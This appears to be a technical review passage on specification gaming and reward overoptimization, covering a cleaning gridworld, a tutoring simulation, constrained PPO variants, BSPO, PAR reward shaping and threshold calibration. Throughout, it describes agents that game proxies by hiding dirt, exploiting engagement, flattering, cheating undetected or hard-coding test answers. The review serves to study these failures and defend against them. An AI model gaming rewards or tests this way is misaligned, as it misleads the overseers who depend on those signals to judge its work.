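*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small environment where the agent can satisfy a sensor without doing its job. A robot on a five-by-five grid has 40 steps to clean up four units of dirt. It can pick up one unit at a time and take it to a bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so the robot earns sensor reward both for covering dirt and for picking it up. True reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

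Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each unit of dirt that the robot covers, and for any unit that it is still carrying at the end. Each unit has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Sensor reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, and therefore over the whole episode,

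sensor reward = true reward + cost.

An agent trained on the sensor reward alone covered two units and delivered none, for a true reward of 0. An agent trained with both the sensor reward and the cost ended with the same sensor reading, but it delivered two of the four units and covered none.

The identity makes this problem much easier than constraining a learned reward, because it implies that sensor reward minus cost equals true reward. Subtracting the cost with a weight of 1 would therefore give the agent the true objective, apart from discounting and a small bonus that Osei added to guide the robot towards dirt and the bin. Osei used a weight of 2.0, which amounts to training on true reward minus cost. The agent never observed the true reward directly, but its training signal contained the same information.

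Osei calls this constrained reinforcement learning, but a weight that stays fixed throughout training is a penalty. An actual constraint that kept the cost in each episode from exceeding K would guarantee that the true reward is at least the sensor reward minus K. Osei proves this but does not train an agent with such a limit.

The comparison is also uneven because the agent with the penalty trained for 800 episodes and the other for 500. Both used a single layout, and each agent's results come from one final episode.

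Demonstrations also complicate the comparison. Half of each training batch for the penalized agent came from 20 recorded episodes in which the robot actually delivered dirt. Osei describes these demonstrations only as part of the fix, but lists them among the settings that apply to both agents unless noted otherwise, so it is unclear whether the baseline agent had them. This matters because in an earlier version of the experiment, the agent's true reward fell back towards the baseline as new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations. The penalty removes the incentive to cover dirt, but the agent apparently needed examples to learn the longer task of delivering it.

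Two details in the results also need correcting. The penalized agent had a cost of 1 without covering any dirt, so it must have picked up a third unit and failed to deliver it, although Osei says its policy does not do this. The baseline's sensor reading rose by three, from 20 to 23, but Osei's check of the identity counts only two units. Neither correction affects the main result, because the baseline delivered nothing.

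### An exploit in a tutoring task

In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) studied simulated tutoring systems that earn reward for keeping students engaged. Their method uses a feasibility rule to block any lesson whose prerequisites the student has not mastered. Constraints with multipliers then limit several costs, including the cost of engagement that produces no learning.

One test has five concepts that students must learn in order, and each episode lasts five steps. An action named "hack", available at every step, earns an engagement reward of 1.0 and teaches nothing. A permitted lesson earns 0.6 and has an 80% chance of teaching the student a concept they haven't mastered. The feasibility rule never blocks the hack, so only the constraints discourage it. One of the costs equals 1 whenever the system earns reward and the student learns nothing, so the hack always incurs this cost.

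Olukola and Rahimi compared their method with unconstrained training and with a filter that removes the exploit after training. Their published costs show how each system spent its time, with later steps discounted slightly:

| Method | Exploit | Lesson, nothing learned | Lesson, concept learned | Engagement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 93% | 1% | 5% | 4.77 |
| Filter after training | 0% | 74% | 26% | 2.94 |
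| Constraints during training | 30% | 22% | 47% | 3.54 |

Constrained training produced far more learning than either alternative. The filter blocked the exploit, but the system had learned little about teaching, and most of its lessons taught nothing. A system that always taught the next unmastered concept would spend 80% of its time on successful lessons.

Olukola and Rahimi also count the higher engagement reward as an advantage over filtering, and describe the result as a higher-return safe policy. But lessons alone can't produce a total reward above 2.94, because each one adds only 0.6. Using the exploit 30% of the time adds 0.60, which accounts for the whole difference between 2.94 and 3.54. The exploit rate also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

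The constraint worked better in a simpler version where the agent made a single choice between the exploit and an honest lesson. The agent chose the exploit 99.9% of the time with unconstrained training and 0.04% of the time with constrained training. Filtering removed the exploit, but the policy had never learned to choose the lesson, so it earned almost nothing.

In larger simulations with neural networks, constraints reduced the cost of engagement without learning by only 15%, from 27.1 to 23.1. Olukola and Rahimi report that fixed penalties had no effect in these simulations. The published results for penalties match the unconstrained results to every digit, for penalty weights from 0.05 to 5. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the match to a very weak training signal, but it could also mean that the penalty never affected training. These results are therefore poor evidence that constraints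 work better than penalties.

They also used records from two real tutoring platforms, where 26.5% and 3.1% of interactions were correct answers with no recorded gain in mastery. This shows that students can engage without any measured gain in learning. It doesn't show that either platform exploited this, since students often practise things they already know. The simulation based on the second platform has exactly the same unconstrained results as the earlier simulation with 15 concepts, so it probably doesn't provide independent confirmation.

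### When the cost misses an exploit

In both experiments, the designers knew the exploit and wrote a cost that detected it. A small change to the cleaning task shows how much depends on this. Suppose the robot can also sweep dirt off the edge of the grid. The sensor then counts the square as clean, but the cost doesn't change, so the identity becomes

sensor reward = true reward + cost + dirt swept away.

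A robot that sweeps away all four units gets the maximum sensor reward, a cost of 0 and a true reward of 0. It satisfies even the strictest cost limit, and raising the penalty weight makes no difference.

The tutoring constraint similarly depends on knowing what students have learned. The simulator provides this information, but a real system has to estimate it. Olukola and Rahimi tested their method with random errors in the mastery estimates and found that reward fell by less than 0.4%. However, they added the errors only after training, so the policy could not learn to exploit them. For example, if showing a student the answer just before a question raised the mastery estimate, the system could earn engagement reward this way without incurring the cost.

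A reward model is more like the cost in these modified examples, because it may miss exploits that were absent from its training data.

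## Did capping reward models work in language-model training?

Capping worked in the most direct test, which Moskovitz and colleagues ran on a small dialogue model. Policies trained to bring two imperfect rewards up to set levels scored better than policies trained to maximize the same rewards. A 2025 rerun with a language-model-based reward model had less encouraging results. In both studies, the only other objective in the successful or best-known version of the method was to stay close to the starting policy, so neither study shows whether a constraint still works when it conflicts with a task reward.

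### Two rewards and a stand-in for quality

The policy was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It read a snippet from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, and had to write the next line.

Two rewards compared the model's reply with the real one. METEOR, a machine-translation metric, measures how closely the replies match in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise. Both are imperfect proxies that training can overoptimize, though neither is a learned reward in the strict sense, since METEOR is a formula and the classifier predicts categories rather than preferences.

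Human ratings would have cost too much, so an evaluation score built from six other automatic metrics served as true quality. Three metrics measure word overlap with the real reply, and three measure variety and length. After rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1,

evaluation score = ½ · (average of the overlap metrics) + ½ · (average of the variety and length metrics).

Two of the three overlap metrics are versions of BLEU, which therefore makes up a third of the total. Moskovitz and colleagues say they wanted a score for which Goodhart's law would hold for both rewards, and were not aiming to model human preferences. We can therefore use the experiment to compare how methods cope with overoptimization, but not to estimate how often it happens.

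### Finding the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues call the level at which raising a reward starts to lower true quality its proxy point.

To find these points, they trained policies to maximize one reward alone, with no KL term, and tracked the evaluation score. They did this five times for each reward, and the evaluation score rose and then fell for both.

Finding each reward's proxy point separately isn't enough when training uses both rewards. Suppose, as a made-up example, that true quality equals s − s²/4, where s is the sum of rewards A and B, so it peaks at s = 2. If training on A alone leaves B at 0, quality appears to peak at A = 2. If B rises half as fast as A, the apparent peak is at A = 1.33, because B contributes the other 0.67. Correlation between the rewards therefore moves the proxy point. If the rewards are uncorrelated, training on B alone also gives a proxy point of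 2. But using both points as targets gives s = 4, where quality has fallen back to 0, although A = B = 1 would have reached the peak.

To find a joint proxy point, the researchers plotted the evaluation score against METEOR and intent together, fitted a curved surface to the data from all ten runs, and took its highest point. This gave targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the proxy points found for each measure separately.

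The joint point is a prediction, since no run had reached the top of the fitted surface. The surface is a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, so it has 66 coefficients and is very flexible. The researchers therefore ignored regions with few data points. They also found that the peak stayed in the same area when they reduced evaluations per run from 20 to 5.

### Five training methods

The main comparison covered five methods, all based on PPO:

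| Method | What training maximizes | Targets for METEOR and intent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the two rewards, with a KL limit | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of each reward to its target, with fixed weights | Built into the objective |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting policy | At least the target |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the two rewards, with a KL limit | At most the target |
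| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting policy | Exactly the target |

PPO uses the two rewards as its objective. μ-PPO follows the constraint formulation, but maximizes negative KL divergence instead of a task reward such as passing tests. All-PPO only caps the rewards.

With a single reward that started below its target, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO would have the same solution, because the policy would stop at the target. With two rewards, raising METEOR to its target may also raise the intent reward past its own target. ξ-PPO can correct this because its multipliers range from −1 to 1, and a negative multiplier pushes a reward back down. μ-PPO keeps its weights between 0 and 1, so it can only reduce the upward push on a reward.

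The multipliers needed some practical fixes. Early in training, the critic's estimates of future reward were inaccurate, so the algorithm sometimes treated a constraint as met when it wasn't, or the reverse. The researchers replaced these estimates with the rewards that replies earned. Critics in safe reinforcement learning cause a similar problem when they underestimate future cost.

### The constrained methods scored higher

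Each method had five training runs of 128,000 steps. ξ-PPO and μ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The constraints worked as intended. ξ-PPO brought both rewards to about their targets, All-PPO kept them below, and μ-PPO kept them at or above. The intent score kept rising past its target under μ-PPO, which may explain why μ-PPO finished slightly behind ξ-PPO.

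The differences between methods were modest. The plotted training curves range only from about 0.58 to 0.70, even including early training. The researchers also scored sample replies to three prompts, and the scores average 0.68 for ξ-PPO, 0.66 for μ-PPO, 0.63 for both PPO and All-PPO, and 0.61 for PPO-SAT. Three replies per method are far too few to rank the methods, but they give a rough idea of the size of the differences.

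The comparison was reasonably fair to PPO. Its weights were the best of ten trial runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. PPO-SAT also had ten trial runs for its weights.

All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained methods, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Its objective is to raise the same rewards that its constraints hold down, so the multipliers oscillate. Averaging several runs in a graph can hide these oscillations. ξ-PPO's multiplier for METEOR also oscillated, but with long stable periods in between.

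PPO-SAT's poor result is weak evidence about fixed weights in general. PPO-SAT has the same targets as ξ-PPO but uses fixed weights, and the algorithm as published penalizes the squared distance between each individual reward and its target, rather than between the average reward and its target. A single reply can only score 0 or 1 on intent. With a target of 0.48, the penalty is 0.48² = 0.23 for a reply that misses the intent and 0.52² = 0.27 for one that matches it. The formula therefore slightly favours missing the intent every time, instead of matching it 48% of the time.

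The constrained methods may therefore have outperformed PPO because they had explicit targets, because they adjusted the weights during training, or both. Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that the adjustment matters, and note that fixing the weights at the best multipliers might not give the same policy. In theory, fixed weights should give the same policy, because closeness to the starting policy breaks the ties that Szepesvári describes. Training PPO with the final multipliers as fixed weights would have helped separate the two explanations.

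### Longer training

The researchers also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three runs each and otherwise the same settings, and ξ-PPO was more stable. This makes sense because the best fixed weights for PPO depend on when training stops. Weights that raise the rewards to a good level in 128,000 steps may push them too far in 384,000, whereas ξ-PPO's targets stay the same however long training runs.

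ξ-PPO was not completely stable either. After about twice the usual training time, one of its three runs fell below the METEOR target, and its evaluation score dropped too. A developer could at least have seen this failure coming from the METEOR score, without access to true quality.

### Changing the targets

Raising or lowering both targets by 10% made ξ-PPO worse. With lower targets, the evaluation score rose faster at first, because the policy soon met the targets and could return to staying close to its starting point, but the score levelled off at a lower value. With higher targets, the KL term had little influence on training, and the rewards rose past the point where they were useful. Using the joint proxy point for the targets also worked better than using the two separate ones.

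A 10% change moves the intent target by 0.048, which is most of the range covered by the plot of the runs trained on intent alone (about 0.44 to 0.50). The test therefore shows that the targets were in roughly the right place, but not how precisely developers need to set them.

Finding the targets took ten runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them during a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead algorithm, a search method from 1965 that needs only the evaluation score and not its gradient. With two rewards, it works with a triangle of three candidate pairs of targets:

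1. Choose three pairs near the starting policy's own scores.
2. Train with ξ-PPO towards each pair, and measure the evaluation score there.
3. Replace the worst pair with one on the opposite side of the other two. Go further in that direction if the new pair is the best so far, and less far if it is poor. If neither works, shrink the triangle towards the best pair.
4. Repeat, and keep the best pair found.

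The run lasted 256,000 steps, twice as long as a normal one. Ten trial runs and a final run would take about 1.4 million steps, so the search cut the total by more than 80%, and the resulting policy still scored well. But in one example, the search settled on a local peak instead of the best point on the fitted surface. The researchers also warn that the range of achievable targets was small, so the first three pairs of targets may already have included a good one.

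In a further test with BLEU as a third reward, the search again beat PPO, using a third as many steps. However, the paper's evaluation score also includes BLEU, so one of the proxies was part of the "true" score it was meant to approximate.

Every version of the method needs some way to measure true quality, either to find the targets in advance or to guide the search. The researchers say unconstrained methods share this weakness. Developers who can measure true quality during training can also stop training when it starts to fall. Choosing when to stop is harder with several rewards, because each may peak at a different time.

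### A high evaluation score did not mean a good reply

In the sample replies, the evaluation score tracks quality only loosely. In one conversation, a patient with a sore throat and headache is about to be examined. The ξ-PPO reply, a sensible question about the patient's condition and whether there is a fever, scored 0.70. The μ-PPO reply, which begins "What's wrong with your food?", scored 0.67. The PPO reply, which includes a question about what the matter is and the remark "You're always so busy", scored 0.64.

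In another conversation, someone has just been rejected by New York University. The real reply in the transcript expresses sympathy. ξ-PPO's reply, "What did you do?", scored 0.65, while PPO-SAT's reply, which included "Did something happen to you?", scored 0.62. A human rater seems unlikely to prefer ξ-PPO's answer.

These are only a few replies from a weak model, but a method can get the best score on this evaluation without being the best by human standards. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments similarly would not detect a mismatch between the "gold" labels and what people want.

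### Nothing pushed against the rewards

The two winning methods maximized closeness to the starting policy. For a single learned reward with average L(π), the problem with a multiplier λ is

maximize −KL(π‖π₀) + λ·(L(π) − θ).

If λ is positive, dividing by it doesn't change which policy is best, and θ is a constant. The problem is therefore the same as

maximize L(π) − (1/λ)·KL(π‖π₀).

This is the standard objective with a KL term, except that the constraint sets the weight on that term automatically so that the learned reward ends up at θ. With two rewards, the multipliers also set the rewards' relative weights. This is useful, but it mainly solves the problem of when to stop optimizing.

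The earlier example with five responses shows how much depends on the quantity being maximized. The starting policy gives each response a fifth of the time. Suppose the average learned reward has to reach 0.75:

| Policy | Average learned reward | Share of undetected cheats | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.66 | 20% | 0.36 |
| Stays as close as possible to the start | 0.75 | 20% | 0.39 |
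| Maximizes task reward, with a KL weight of 1 | 0.75 | 83% | 0.05 |

Both trained policies meet the same constraint on the same reward model. The policy that stays close to its starting point gains nothing from cheating, and its quality improves slightly. The policy that maximizes task reward cheats most of the time and adds enough flattery to bring its average score up to 0.75.

Moskovitz and colleagues' result is evidence for the policy in the middle row. All-PPO had no opposing task reward either, because it maximized the same METEOR and intent scores that it capped.

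### A rerun with a larger model and a reward model

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested ξ-PPO in a more realistic setting, as one of five baselines for a new method. The policy was Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the researchers treated a larger reward model's scores as the truth. They trained this gold model, based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on 57,000 preference pairs. They then used it to relabel 30,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on those, with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters.

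The other baselines were PPO without a KL term, PPO with a KL penalty, and two methods that combined four reward models. One of those two methods used the lowest of the four scores, and the other subtracted a penalty when the scores differed.

The researchers set the target for constrained PPO by running ordinary PPO several times and recording the learned reward at which the gold score began to fall. They used the most conservative of these values. They also changed how the algorithm limits the multiplier, because the original version reacted too slowly in their shorter runs.

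Constrained PPO kept the learned reward near its target, but the gold score continued to change. The researchers conclude that the learned reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins. They also found that constrained PPO was unstable to train and that its response length varied more unpredictably than under any other method. Their own method reached a higher gold score than constrained PPO and the other baselines with all three sizes of reward model.

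As in the Gaussian model, a steady score doesn't guarantee steady quality. In theory, though, only one policy with a given average score is closest to the starting policy, and the gold score should settle once training reaches it. The gold score's continued change suggests that training hadn't converged, which is consistent with the instability.

The way the researchers set the target could also cause problems. They found the proxy point by following policies that maximized the reward with no KL term. Constrained PPO can reach the same score with different responses and different errors, so the gold score at the target may be higher or lower than in the original runs.

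The rerun also removed one of the method's main advantages. Moskovitz and colleagues had two rewards and credited much of their success to finding the right balance between them. With one reward, the constraint determines only the strength of the KL term, which makes the poorer result less surprising. Constrained PPO was also a baseline in a paper that introduces a competing method, so it may not have been tuned as carefully as it could have been.

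### Avoiding unfamiliar text instead of high scores

Under the new method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), a high score is suspicious only when the response is unlike the reward model's training data.

To detect such responses, the researchers gave the reward model a second output that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in its own training data. BSPO treats a token as unsupported if this output gives it a probability below about one in ten thousand, and a response as unsupported if it contains at least one such token.

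The researchers compared responses from three PPO runs with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. When the PPO response was supported, the reward model and the gold model preferred the same response in 72% to 76% of cases, close to the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test data. When it was unsupported, they did so in only 58% to 62% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew as training continued.

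BSPO acts on the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow each token:

- if the token is supported, the critic learns its usual estimate
- if the token is unsupported, the critic learns a fixed value lower than any it would normally predict

Training then steers the policy away from unsupported tokens. In the exact version of the method, this does not change the values of policies that use only supported tokens, and the researchers prove that training converges to the best of these policies. A cap would stop the learned reward from rising even where the reward model is accurate. A KL penalty discourages even moves towards text that is well represented in the reward model's training data. In the experiments, BSPO could move the policy further from its starting point than PPO with a KL penalty could before the gold score began to fall.

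The researchers also ran a test with GPT-4o as the judge in place of the gold model. It compared policies at two points in training with the original Alpaca-7B:

| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest of four reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The learned reward rose throughout for all three methods, so PPO shows the usual pattern of overoptimization. This test did not include constrained PPO.

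BSPO can't correct mistakes that the reward model makes on familiar text. Even for supported responses, the reward model disagreed with the gold model in about a quarter of the comparisons. The researchers say the method assumes a well-trained reward model. Their experiments also didn't train the policy on a separate task reward, which could lead it to exploit the remaining errors. A program that passes its tests by hard-coding the answers can consist entirely of ordinary tokens, so BSPO would not penalize it.

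## How can the threshold be set, and what if it is wrong?

The constraint has no effect if the threshold is too low, and it pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates if the threshold is too high. The range of good thresholds can be wide or very narrow, depending on the reward model's errors.

Moskovitz and colleagues needed a measure of true quality to find their targets. Later researchers have tried calibrating a threshold on labelled responses, replacing it with a gradual cap, and using many thresholds at once.

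### Too low, too high and out of reach

The four-response example shows what happens as the threshold rises. With a per-response constraint and no KL term, the policy picks the response with the highest task reward among those that pass:

| Threshold | Choice | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Caught cheat | 0.1 |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.6 | Strong honest | 0.6 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | Plain honest | 0.8 |
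| Above 0.8, up to 1.0 | Flattery | 0.3 |

A threshold of 0.2 or less excludes nothing, so the multiplier stays at zero. Only flattery meets a threshold above 0.8. If the undetected cheat (learned reward 0.7) is available, it is chosen at every threshold up to 0.7, and only thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8 produce an honest response.

Now suppose the average learned reward must reach 1.1, which no response can achieve. The shortfall is always at least 0.1, so every update raises the multiplier λ, and it never stops growing. With a KL weight of 1 and equal starting probabilities, the model flatters 99% of the time once λ reaches 30. Dividing the training objective by λ shows why:

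T/λ + L − KL/λ

As λ grows, the task reward and the KL term become negligible relative to the learned reward. Training then in effect maximizes the learned reward as an objective, without the KL term's usual protection against overoptimization.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure deliberately. They required a simulated game character never to touch the ground, then replaced this impossible constraint with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier kept growing, the critic's errors became extremely large and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the weights on the task and the constraints so that they added up to 1.

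Rescaling doesn't protect the task, because the task's weight shrinks as the constraint weights grow. In another test, the character could meet five constraints one at a time while doing its task. With all five at once, it met them but failed the task entirely. Adding a constraint that it reach its goal in 99% of episodes fixed this.

A growing multiplier doesn't prove that a threshold is impossible to meet. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) studies GRPO, a popular algorithm that rescales rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt. If developers add up the weighted rewards before rescaling, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weights of the other rewards. Rescaling each reward separately made the multipliers better behaved.

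Developers can also check before training whether a threshold can be met. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) average the highest estimated reward of any response to each prompt, then subtract a margin for estimation error. If the result exceeds the threshold, some policy can meet the threshold.

Finding the best possible response is impractical for a language model, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* offers an alternative. It proves that the largest gain in learned reward at a given KL weight β is a covariance under the starting policy:

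gain = Cov( r, e^(r/β) / average of e^(r/β) )

Developers can therefore estimate the gain using only the starting model's responses. But a limited sample may miss rare responses with very high scores, as it may in Huang and colleagues' estimate of λ*.

These checks show which scores are achievable, but not which scores indicate good responses. Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by stating thresholds as frequencies, such as looking at a marker 90% of the time or staying off lava 99% of the time. A reward model's scores have no such plain meaning, so developers need labels to interpret them.

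### Reading a threshold off labelled responses

Satisficing is Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough option. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a threshold. It steers an existing model's output during generation, without further training.

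To choose the threshold, the researchers generated responses with a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them for harmlessness with a reward model. The scores ran from −36 to 0. They divided this range into six equal bins and asked GPT-4 whether each response was harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so the researchers suggest −12 as a threshold.

The sample seems small. The paper reports 20 responses per bin, which would put only 40 above −12. If 36 of those were harmless, the 95% confidence interval for the harmless rate would run from 77% to 96%. A single threshold for all prompts is also questionable, because scores on different prompts may not be comparable.

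SITAlign chooses each token in four steps:

1. Take ten candidate tokens from the model.
2. For each candidate, estimate the final helpfulness and harmlessness scores by having a baseline model complete the response.
3. Calculate the multiplier λ needed to bring the average harmlessness score across the candidates up to the threshold.
4. Multiply each candidate's probability by exp[(helpfulness + λ·harmlessness)/β], rescale the results to add up to 1, and sample a token.

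Because the constraint applies to an average over possible next tokens, a finished response can still score below −12.

Searching for λ at every token would be slow, so the researchers use a formula, but their derivation contains an error. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' harmlessness scores, and θ the threshold. With one constraint, a KL weight of 1 and helpfulness left aside, the published formula gives

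λ = (θ − m) / (m² + s²).

The derivation uses a rough approximation of a logarithm, which drops a term as large as those it keeps. Restoring that term gives λ = (θ − m)/s². If m = −15, s = 3 and θ = −12, the corrected λ is 0.33 and the published one is 0.013. The published value would raise the average score by only about 0.1 of the 3 points needed. The published value also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scale.

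The researchers compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding, which maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards. GPT-4 judged how often each method's responses beat or tied with those of a baseline model. With helpfulness as the objective and harmlessness as the constraint, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of multi-objective decoding. With humour as the constraint, the improvement was about 10%.

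Multi-objective decoding did better on the constrained rewards, so the two methods made different trade-offs. The weighted sum might have achieved similar results with a lower weight on harmlessness.

As the threshold rose, the win rate on the constrained reward increased and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that reaching a threshold is enough. But the win rate could also have levelled off because the decoder can't reach higher scores, or because higher scores no longer mean better responses. The researchers leave open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

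### Does the calibration survive selection?

The 90% figure describes ordinary responses, but a constrained policy favours the passing responses that earn the most task reward. Suppose 10% of passing responses are harmful and earn more task reward than the others, perhaps because detailed answers to dangerous questions seem helpful. If every response must pass and the KL weight is 1, the harmless share falls quickly:

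| Extra task reward for harmful responses | Harmless share of responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 31% |

The reward model and the threshold are the same in every row, and only the mix of passing responses changes.

Optimization can weaken the calibration even without a separate task reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained policies on a reward model, then used it to estimate the chance that a trained policy's response would beat the starting model's. These estimates matched the win rate judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, fairly well up to about 0.8, but the relationship weakened above that.

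Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a predicted 0.8 chance of being preferred corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points in reward score. A threshold below this lead would have been in the more reliable range for those policies. But a policy also trained on a conflicting task reward might run into errors at lower scores.

A calibration remains valid under selection if it limits the error on every possible response. If the reward model never overrates a response by more than 0.2, raising the threshold by 0.2 is enough, whichever responses training favours. Latham and Moharrami derive such a limit by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. They warn that the limit doesn't automatically apply to neural reward models, and that more preference data may not remove the error if the assumption is wrong. Without such a limit, the margin may have to grow with task pressure, as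 in the Gaussian model.

### Flattening the reward instead of cutting it off

Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward (PAR), reduces the incentive to reach very high scores. If r is the score of the policy's response and r₁, …, r_M are the scores of M responses from the starting model to the same prompt, the reward used in training is

(1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_m),

where σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry model. This is the reward model's average predicted chance that the new response beats a starting one. It always lies between 0 and 1. With one reference response, raising the lead from 0 to 1 point adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01.

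In the main experiment, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. DeepSeek-V3 judged the results on two benchmarks. The win rates are against the starting model and adjust for response length:

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
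| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the unshaped reward made the model useless. In one sample, a user asked for help with a presentation about aerospace electronics, and the model replied with a meaningless string of technical and cosmic terms. The baseline was also weak, with a KL weight of only 0.005. In a separate test, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate.

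Clipping probably failed because its limits rose with the policy's scores. Fixed caps did reduce overoptimization, so a cap doesn't have to be gradual to help.

Fu and colleagues also tried a steep sigmoid, close to a hard threshold, centred 3 points above the starting model's scores. The policy improved slowly at first and later overoptimized. The threshold's position may have contributed as much as its steepness, because a 3-point lead means a predicted win rate of 95%, well above the 80% at which the predictions became less reliable.

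PAR's advantage varied across models and algorithms. With PPO, training on the unshaped reward collapsed in two of four models and gradually lowered the win rate in a third. PAR prevented both problems, and the fourth model was stable without it. With GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model overoptimized both with and without PAR. Its win rate ended at about 62% with PAR and 52% without, compared with about 74% for direct preference optimization. A Qwen model trained with GRPO had a slightly higher win rate without PAR (84%) than with it (81%).

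Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps mainly by stabilizing the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's rescaling may also undo PAR's flattening of high rewards. In a group of two responses, rewards of 0.98 and 0.99 become −1 and +1, just as 0.50 and 0.73 do.

The win rates came from language models' judgments, but two authors also rated 200 comparisons for one PAR run. They agreed with the automated judge about 75% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. PAR barely improved the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was keeping performance high for longer, which makes it easier to stop training at a good time.

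With a soft cap, a large enough task reward can outweigh even the worst score from the reward model. If developers add PAR with weight w to the task reward, a bad score can lower a response's total reward by at most w points. With a constraint, the multiplier would instead rise until the policy met the threshold, if the policy could meet it. The soft cap also keeps a small incentive to improve at high scores, whereas a constraint has no effect once the policy exceeds the threshold.

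Flattening also makes it harder for very high scores to offset very low ones. Suppose half of a policy's responses score 4 points below the starting model and half score 8 points above it. The average lead is 2 points, but PAR gives this policy an average reward of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a policy whose responses all lead by 2. PAR is therefore more like a constraint on each response than a constraint on the average. Fu and colleagues did not test PAR with a separate task reward.

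### Many requirements, tested on new ones

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose Aligned-PAC learning, which replaces a single threshold with many requirements. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard framework for studying how well learning carries over to new examples. Each requirement has a loss function that measures failure, a distribution of situations to test, and a threshold for the acceptable average loss.

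For example, a driving system could have one requirement for ordinary driving and another for avoiding collisions in dangerous situations. Very smooth ordinary driving could not make up for failing the collision requirement, but good results could still offset bad ones within each requirement.

If 𝒯 is the distribution that requirements come from, the goal is to find a model h that minimizes the probability of violating a random requirement:

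P over (ℓ, D, τ) from 𝒯 of [ average over x from D of ℓ(h, x) > τ ].

Success on the training requirements could be misleading, so developers also test the model on new ones. For this test, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the squared-excess loss, where u is the model's average loss on a requirement:

max(0, u − τ)².

The squared excess is the square of the amount by which a model's average loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if the model meets the requirement. With a threshold of 0.1, an average loss of 0.3 gives a squared excess of 0.04. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average squared excess over all requirements in 𝒯 minus the average over the training requirements.

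Theorem 1 says how much testing is enough to estimate this gap to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. Developers need N fresh requirements with k examples each, where

N = 8·ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

An error of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each. Doing the same amount of testing on randomly chosen training requirements doubles the total to 70,120 examples.

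Because the loss is squared, an error of 0.1 in the estimated gap can hide violations larger than 0.1. If a model met every training requirement but exceeded every other threshold by 0.3, the gap would be only 0.09, so the test could estimate it as zero. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. A more efficient estimator needs fewer examples than this when the error is small, but the number of fresh requirements still grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error.

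A smaller test accepts the model only if it passes every sampled requirement. With 60 fresh requirements and 35 examples each, a model that violates more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a good model may fail by chance if its true loss is close to a threshold.

Both guarantees assume that developers draw the test requirements independently from the fixed distribution 𝒯 and choose the model before testing it. If they use the results to improve the model, they need new requirements for the next test. The losses and thresholds must also lie between 0 and 1.

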